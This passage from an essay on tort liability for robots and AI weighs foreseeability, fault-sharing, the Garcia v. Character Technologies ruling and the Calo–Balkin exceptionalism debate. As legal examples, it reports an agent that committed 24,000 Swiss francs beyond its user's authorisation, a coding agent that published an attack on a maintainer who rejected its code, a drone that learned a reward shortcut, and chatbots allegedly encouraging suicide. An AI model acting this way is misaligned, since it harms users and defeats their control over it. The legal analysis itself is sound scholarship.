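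This would give more plaintiffs a hearing, but it wouldn't solve Calo's problem. The hybrid car's designers would mainly argue about proximate cause, which Abungu leaves unchanged because he thinks juries already handle it fairly. Weil's proposal is more relevant to the poisoned family because it applies to proximate cause. Neither proposal would help someone injured by a robot whose maker had run every reasonable test.

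### Dividing fault among several defendants

Yao raises a different objection, that broad foreseeability may show somebody owed a duty of care but doesn't show how to divide the fault. In Abungu's hospital, the developer and the hospital both knew in a general way that a scheduling error could kill a patient, and perhaps an employee who approved the schedule did too. If all of them could foresee the type of harm, foreseeability gives a jury no reason to assign 80 percent of the blame to the developer rather than 20.

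Yao would have courts begin with the interaction log, a record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. They would look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorized, then ask who could have stopped it. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. If the agent had no spending limit and didn't have to ask for confirmation, Yao would hold the developer or whoever deployed it liable. If Heyneman had knowingly let it spend his money as it saw fit, he would share the blame.

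That loss was financial, but the same questions would help in many injury cases. They would help less when a robot devises its own dangerous way of doing an ordinary chore. The log would show that the owner asked for a clean floor and that the robot chose the method. This would clear the owner, but it wouldn't prove that the manufacturer was careless. Yao would apply strict product liability for defective design to agents that drift away from any plan the user endorsed. However, such claims can still depend on fault because, as Selbst explains, one of the two tests for a design defect is whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design.

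In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are less hopeful that anyone can separate the contributions of people and machines. They would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes for particular industries. Like the guarantee funds that Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose, such schemes could compensate victims who cannot recover damages under negligence law.

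### What courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first prominent American lawsuits over harm linked to an AI chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that his long, intimate conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app led to his death. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida found most of her claims legally possible and allowed them to proceed. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it did not decide whether anyone was at fault.

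The defendants argued that they owed no duty because they had no special relationship with Setzer that would make them responsible for preventing his suicide. The court relied instead on a Florida rule that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the technology was risky, and the court held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk they could control. It didn't ask whether they could have predicted any particular conversation. This is close to the broad approach Abungu recommends, so his reform might change little in Florida.

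The court also held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said, but also about the lack of age checks and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. Plaintiffs can therefore avoid some of the difficulty with emergence by challenging the design that allowed a harmful behavior, without showing that anyone expected the behavior itself.

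Other courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court ruled that Lyft's app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because the app distracted the driver. In 2023, a California state court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms.

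Raqda Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* (2025) presents the Florida ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough for AI harms. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. The ruling supports Sayidali on duty, but it doesn't show how a jury would treat a truly surprising behavior. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the companies had been careless or whether the death was too remote a consequence of their actions.

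Character.AI entered bankruptcy that October, Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Future plaintiffs may therefore care as much about which company can pay as about foreseeability. The Florida court had allowed Garcia to pursue Google as well, on the theory that Google supplied a component of the app and helped integrate it.

Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defense, that the system acted autonomously. But plaintiffs must normally still prove foreseeability, because it is part of their own case.

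Published reports of AI failures also change what counts as foreseeable. According to Yao, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. A developer that later releases a similar agent will find it hard to argue that such retaliation was unforeseeable. Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so the first victim of a new kind of failure may get nothing, but each published incident makes the next victim's case easier to prove.

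## The dispute over whether robotics needs its own law

If courts can deal with most surprising machines by adjusting negligence law, robotics may not need its own law. Lawyers had a similar argument when the Internet was new. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and law professor in Chicago, told a cyberlaw conference in his keynote speech that its subject was a mistake. He compared it to "the law of the horse". Many cases deal with horse sales, veterinary care or people kicked by horses, but he thought a course that collected these cases would be shallow and would miss the principles that unify the law. He added that lawyers knew too little about computers to be writing about them.

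The legal scholars David Johnson and David Post took the opposite extreme position. According to Calo, they saw cyberspace as a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. Its rules would be separate from ordinary law, much like the rules of the sea.

Lawrence Lessig, a leading cyberlaw scholar, took a position between them. He thought that existing principles still applied to the Internet, but that it revealed "latent ambiguities", questions that judges had never had to answer. A court might have to decide, for example, whether email deserves the constitutional protection of a sealed letter or is as exposed as a postcard. In 1999, Lessig answered Easterbrook directly, arguing that lawyers can learn something general about regulation from the Internet, because software can control people as effectively as a statute. A government can ban the copying of digital music, or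 the company that sells the music can use software to make it almost impossible to copy.

### Moderate exceptionalism

Calo also wants a middle position on what makes a technology exceptional. He thinks it qualifies if its arrival in the mainstream requires systematic change to law or legal institutions, to preserve the existing balance of values or, if necessary, replace it. A few new statutes don't meet this standard, and dozens of states already had laws about drones, driverless cars or other robots when he wrote. But the technology doesn't have to produce entirely new doctrines. Negligence existed before the railroad, but Calo thinks railroads arguably led courts to adopt it rapidly as a measure of liability. Radio changed institutions by leading Congress to create the Federal Radio Commission in the 1920s, which later became the Federal Communications Commission.

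Calo responds to Easterbrook that robots undermine the same assumption in several fields of law at once. If a machine causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, criminal lawyers have a victim without a perpetrator, and tort lawyers have trouble showing that the harm was foreseeable. He argues that scholars who study these problems together can learn from one another's solutions.

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, find similar trouble in what courts do after a plaintiff wins. They describe a drone that engineers were training to head for the center of a circle. When it neared the edge, it began flying out instead. The engineers eventually realized that they had switched it off and carried it back inside whenever it left, so it had learned that leaving was the best way to reach the center. This is a real case of unexpected learned behavior, which Calo's 2015 examples lacked,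 although it involved no injury. A judge can order a person to stop doing something and punish disobedience, but an order to a drone has no effect until an engineer translates it into code, and the drone may then find another shortcut.

Calo never says how much change counts as systematic. In his 2014 summary for IEET, Danaher thought it unclear whether robotics had already reached that point. The answer depends partly on the dispute over foreseeability. If courts only have to describe the foreseeable type of harm a little more broadly, the change is marginal and, by Calo's standard, wouldn't make robotics exceptional.

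The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow doubted that robotics needs its own law. According to UW News' *Robotics and the law* (2015), he couldn't think of a legal principle that would be useful for robots but not for computers, or the reverse. Calo replied that robotics has different essential qualities from the Internet and so raises different puzzles. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Doctorow was comparing robots with computers, and a computer can run the same software that makes a robot unpredictable.

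### A new category and a new agency

Besides changes to tort and criminal law, Calo proposes a legal category between person and thing, which he calls "quasi res" (*res* is Latin for "thing"). It would cover machines that people treat as partly social. If someone tries to hit one person and hits another, courts treat him as having intended to hit the second person, but they don't do this if he was aiming at a wall. If a vandal attacks a humanlike robot and injures a bystander, Calo thinks it might make sense to treat the robot like a person for this purpose, even if courts still treat it as an object in other areas of law.

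Calo (2014) also argued for a Federal Robotics Commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution. After reports that Toyotas were accelerating unexpectedly, the Department of Transportation had to find out whether software was responsible. It lacked the expertise, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared the software. Calo thought regulators couldn't keep borrowing outside experts as robots became more common. The aviation regulator was handling drones, the highway safety regulator driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration surgical robots. His commission would build its own expertise and advise these agencies and the states.

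The Toyota episode shows that one department lacked experts. It is weaker evidence that a new agency is needed, since the department could have hired experts. Calo also acknowledges that the Internet, his model of a transformative technology, never got a federal agency of its own.

### Balkin's objection to essential qualities

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, agrees with Calo about most of the legal problems but disputes his method. He accepts that robots behave in emergent ways, prefers to call this emergence rather than "autonomy", and writes that the resulting injuries "may strain traditional concepts of foreseeability". He says that anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will eventually injure somebody, but each potentially liable person may be unable to foresee how and when. He mentions liability without fault as the traditional solution and worries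 that it could stifle innovation in a young field.

Balkin denies that a technology has essential qualities that lawyers can identify apart from how people use it. In the 1980s, the essential feature of a cell phone might have seemed to be making calls away from home, but by 2015 that was no longer its main use. In 1991, the Internet's essential features might have seemed to include anonymity and the ability to cross borders at will. By 1999, it was clearer that governments could control Internet traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. Less than a decade later, the Internet's most prominent feature was how easily strangers could organize joint projects such as open-source software. Calo lists the Internet's qualities as connection, collaboration and control with more than two decades of hindsight, which nobody had about robots.

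Balkin wants lawyers to ask which problems a technology makes newly salient under existing laws and habits. Computers have always been able to injure people, but he argues that robots' capacity to do so stands out to American lawyers because judges had limited liability for financial losses from software and Congress had protected online services. If judges and Congress had chosen differently, a robot that broke someone's arm and a program that emptied their bank account might have raised much the same legal question. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, adds that most countries in the civil law tradition, which includes much of continental Europe, don't separate financial from physical harm this way, so lawyers there would have less reason to single out embodiment.

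Balkin says the same of emergence. Lawyers care about it because existing law has no easy answer to the injuries it causes.

Calo could accept much of this. He wrote that a technology matters to lawyers when it changes human experience in ways that upset a balance the law tries to strike, so he was already describing robots in relation to the law. Legislators who have to act before a technology is in wide use also need a description of it to start from. Balkin's approach helps them less at that stage, because people may not yet have found the uses that will cause trouble.

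### Injuries from software without a body

Balkin also refuses to draw a sharp line between robots and AI systems, and he expected the boundary to blur further. Self-learning programs can unlock gates, trade shares, and threaten or console people, and a market crash can be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone.

Recent lawsuits support him. Users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and US state attorneys general filed their own suits in 2026. The private suits allege that the company released ChatGPT without adequate safeguards, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and contributed to suicides. OpenAI denies liability.

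The claims against chatbot companies are only allegations, but many concern bodily harm. A chatbot that only supplies text isn't a robot by Calo's test. He was right that software companies become more exposed to liability once their products can injure people, but he assumed this would happen when software got a body. A body still makes some difference, because a plaintiff who blames a chatbot for a suicide may have to argue about free speech and the victim's own decisions.

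### Many contributors and selective credit

Calo attributes unpredictability mainly to complex programs, particularly ones that learn. Balkin adds that it can also arise simply because many people build and alter the same system. One company makes the hardware and another the operating system, outside developers add apps, and updates arrive over the Internet without the owner noticing. Each change can interact with the others and give hackers another place to attack. Even if no part of the system learns, it may be impossible to predict what the whole system will do, or to prove afterward whose change caused an accident.

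This account of emergence covers both bugs and learned behavior. Someone harmed by a bug can show that something was wrong with the product but may not know whom to sue, while someone harmed by learned behavior may know whom to sue but have trouble showing that anything was wrong.

Cofone divides emergence into unpredictability and agency. Unpredictability depends on what people could have anticipated, and it helps decide whether a system's programmer or owner is liable. Agency is the system's own ability to respond to legal incentives, and if a system has it, holding the machine liable might make sense. A wild animal, for example, is highly unpredictable but has little agency. The same was true of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after sixteen hours because it had started denying the Holocaust. Cofone argues that Microsoft might bear some responsibility, but that courts should treat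 the company differently from a person who typed the same messages, because Tay's behavior was hard to anticipate.

Cofone wrote in 2018 that no AI system yet had agency. If machines acquire it, he thinks a person's liability should depend mostly on how much control that person had over them. Today's AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but they own nothing, so damages awarded against one would compensate nobody.

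Balkin expects companies to describe emergence differently depending on what is at stake. A company whose program produces a novel or an invention will claim the credit and any legal rights, but if the program defames someone or destroys property, the company will stress that nobody could have predicted it. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, which makes it harder to deny responsibility, but it doesn't address claims of credit.

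### The substitution effect

Balkin doubts that "social valence" is the best name for how people respond to robots. He argues that people usually know a robot isn't alive but are willing to use it in place of a human or an animal for certain purposes, and to treat it as an object when that suits them better. He calls this the substitution effect. Similarly, a substitute teacher gives the lesson but may not get the regular teacher's pension or the full respect of the class.

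Substitution can be emotional, as when a soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, or calculated. A government, for example, may send robots into battle because they have no families and can't die, which makes voters less likely to turn against a war. An employer may prefer robots because they won't join a union. Calo's concept of social valence doesn't cover these decisions, since neither the government nor the employer needs to feel anything about the machines. Balkin also points out that people may see a program as alive because it speaks, even if it has no body.

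The Robovie experiment fits Balkin's account rather well. Most of the children thought the robot could be their friend, but few objected to people owning or selling it. They seem to have treated it as a person only for some purposes, which doesn't require a new category of being.

Judges could also use substitution deliberately. Balkin suggests that courts might pretend a robot had a guilty mind so they could hold its owner or designer liable as they would an employer or an accomplice.

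Richards and Smart (2016), in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, warn lawyers to choose their comparisons for robots carefully. They reject "the Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are just like people and that humanoid robots differ meaningfully from other robots. Their argument is a good reason to be wary of Calo's category between person and object. However, a court can ask how people foreseeably behave around a humanlike machine without believing that the machine resembles a person in any other way.

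### Whether any technology is exceptional

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, builds on Balkin's response and rejects technological exceptionalism altogether. If a technology's own features forced legal change, Jones reasons, existing law would fall short wherever people adopted the technology, and lawmakers would then make the necessary changes. Jones examined the printing press, cameras, computers, the Internet and drones in different cultures and found a much messier and more political history. Jones concludes that no technology has ever been exceptional and urges scholars to study how legal settings shape technologies.

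This is a strong argument against the idea that robots' qualities determine a particular legal response, but a weaker one against Calo's definition, which concerns the changes a society needs to make to protect or rebalance its values. Two countries with different values might both need systematic change but make different changes.

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts the legal uncertainties that technologies in general can create, including gaps and overlaps in existing law. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes this as a move away from trying to justify special legal treatment for robotics and other new technologies.

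### Calo's later work

In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) searched half a century of court cases for evidence and presented nine case studies. In one, a court had to decide whether a robot represented something "animate" for import tariffs. He concluded that faulty ideas about robots lead judges to questionable or contradictory results. But in the Slate article *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* (2016), he acknowledged that the robot was incidental in many of the hundreds of cases he and his assistants had read, and that the result would probably have been the same without it. Those cases arguably fit Easterbrook's "law of the horse" argument against treating a technology as its own field of law.

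Calo worried that judges still saw robots as machines that "do the specific bidding of people", according to Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016). Jones told the same outlet that some judges understood the technical details impressively well. This disagreement can't be settled from the old cases, because most came before robots that learn.

By 2019 Calo was arguing against a sweeping legal change. The tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin had proposed a national scheme that would make manufacturers pay for injuries from driverless cars through a mandatory fund, once these cars made up perhaps a quarter of registered vehicles. Calo's *Commuting to Mars* (2019) objected that they assumed people would go on buying their own cars, when companies or cities might own whole fleets. The Department of Transportation had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it expected the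 intelligence behind automated driving to come from the roads. Since nobody knew how people would use the technology, Calo thought it unwise to stop states and courts from experimenting, a view very close to what Balkin had told him in 2015.

In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, Calo cited Nevada's pioneering driverless car law as an example of a law that came too early. The state wrote it around Google's prototype, and it applied whenever a computer did what a driver would normally do. Luxury carmakers then realized that a car with self-parking or adaptive cruise control would need a special license plate and a $10 million bond. By Calo's account, Nevada had to repeal the law within a year and start again.

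Calo still supports expert regulators. In UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), he called for "truly top-notch expertise within government" and said that states should be free to try different AI laws.

In his new book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025), Calo asks scholars to define a technology, work out how it might affect people, analyze the law against values they have stated openly, and only then choose an intervention. Jotwell's review quotes him as now seeing technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct", where affordances are what an object allows people to do.

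Calo still looks for a technology's essential qualities, despite this apparent concession to Balkin. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, reports that the book's definition step still involves identifying a technology's essential attributes and those that distinguish it from other technologies. Calo likewise told Hendrix that anyone analyzing augmented reality, which adds digital images to a person's view of the world, should ask what is essential to it and what is contingent. But he now expects less from the answer. In 2015 he used essential qualities to forecast which legal disputes robots would cause, while in the book he starts from them to ask how people might build and use a technology differently.

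Calo also told Hendrix that he is an exceptionalist only about people's perception that technology is different, not about its "actual difference". He was comparing technology in general with other social forces, such as religion, so he wasn't retracting his claim that robotics will require systematic legal change.

In the book, Calo goes beyond the physical boundary that was central to his argument in 2015. According to Jotwell, he proposes that tort law should cover software that changes how a person perceives their surroundings, even if nothing touches them. A smart-glasses app that hid a flight of stairs from the wearer would be an obvious case.
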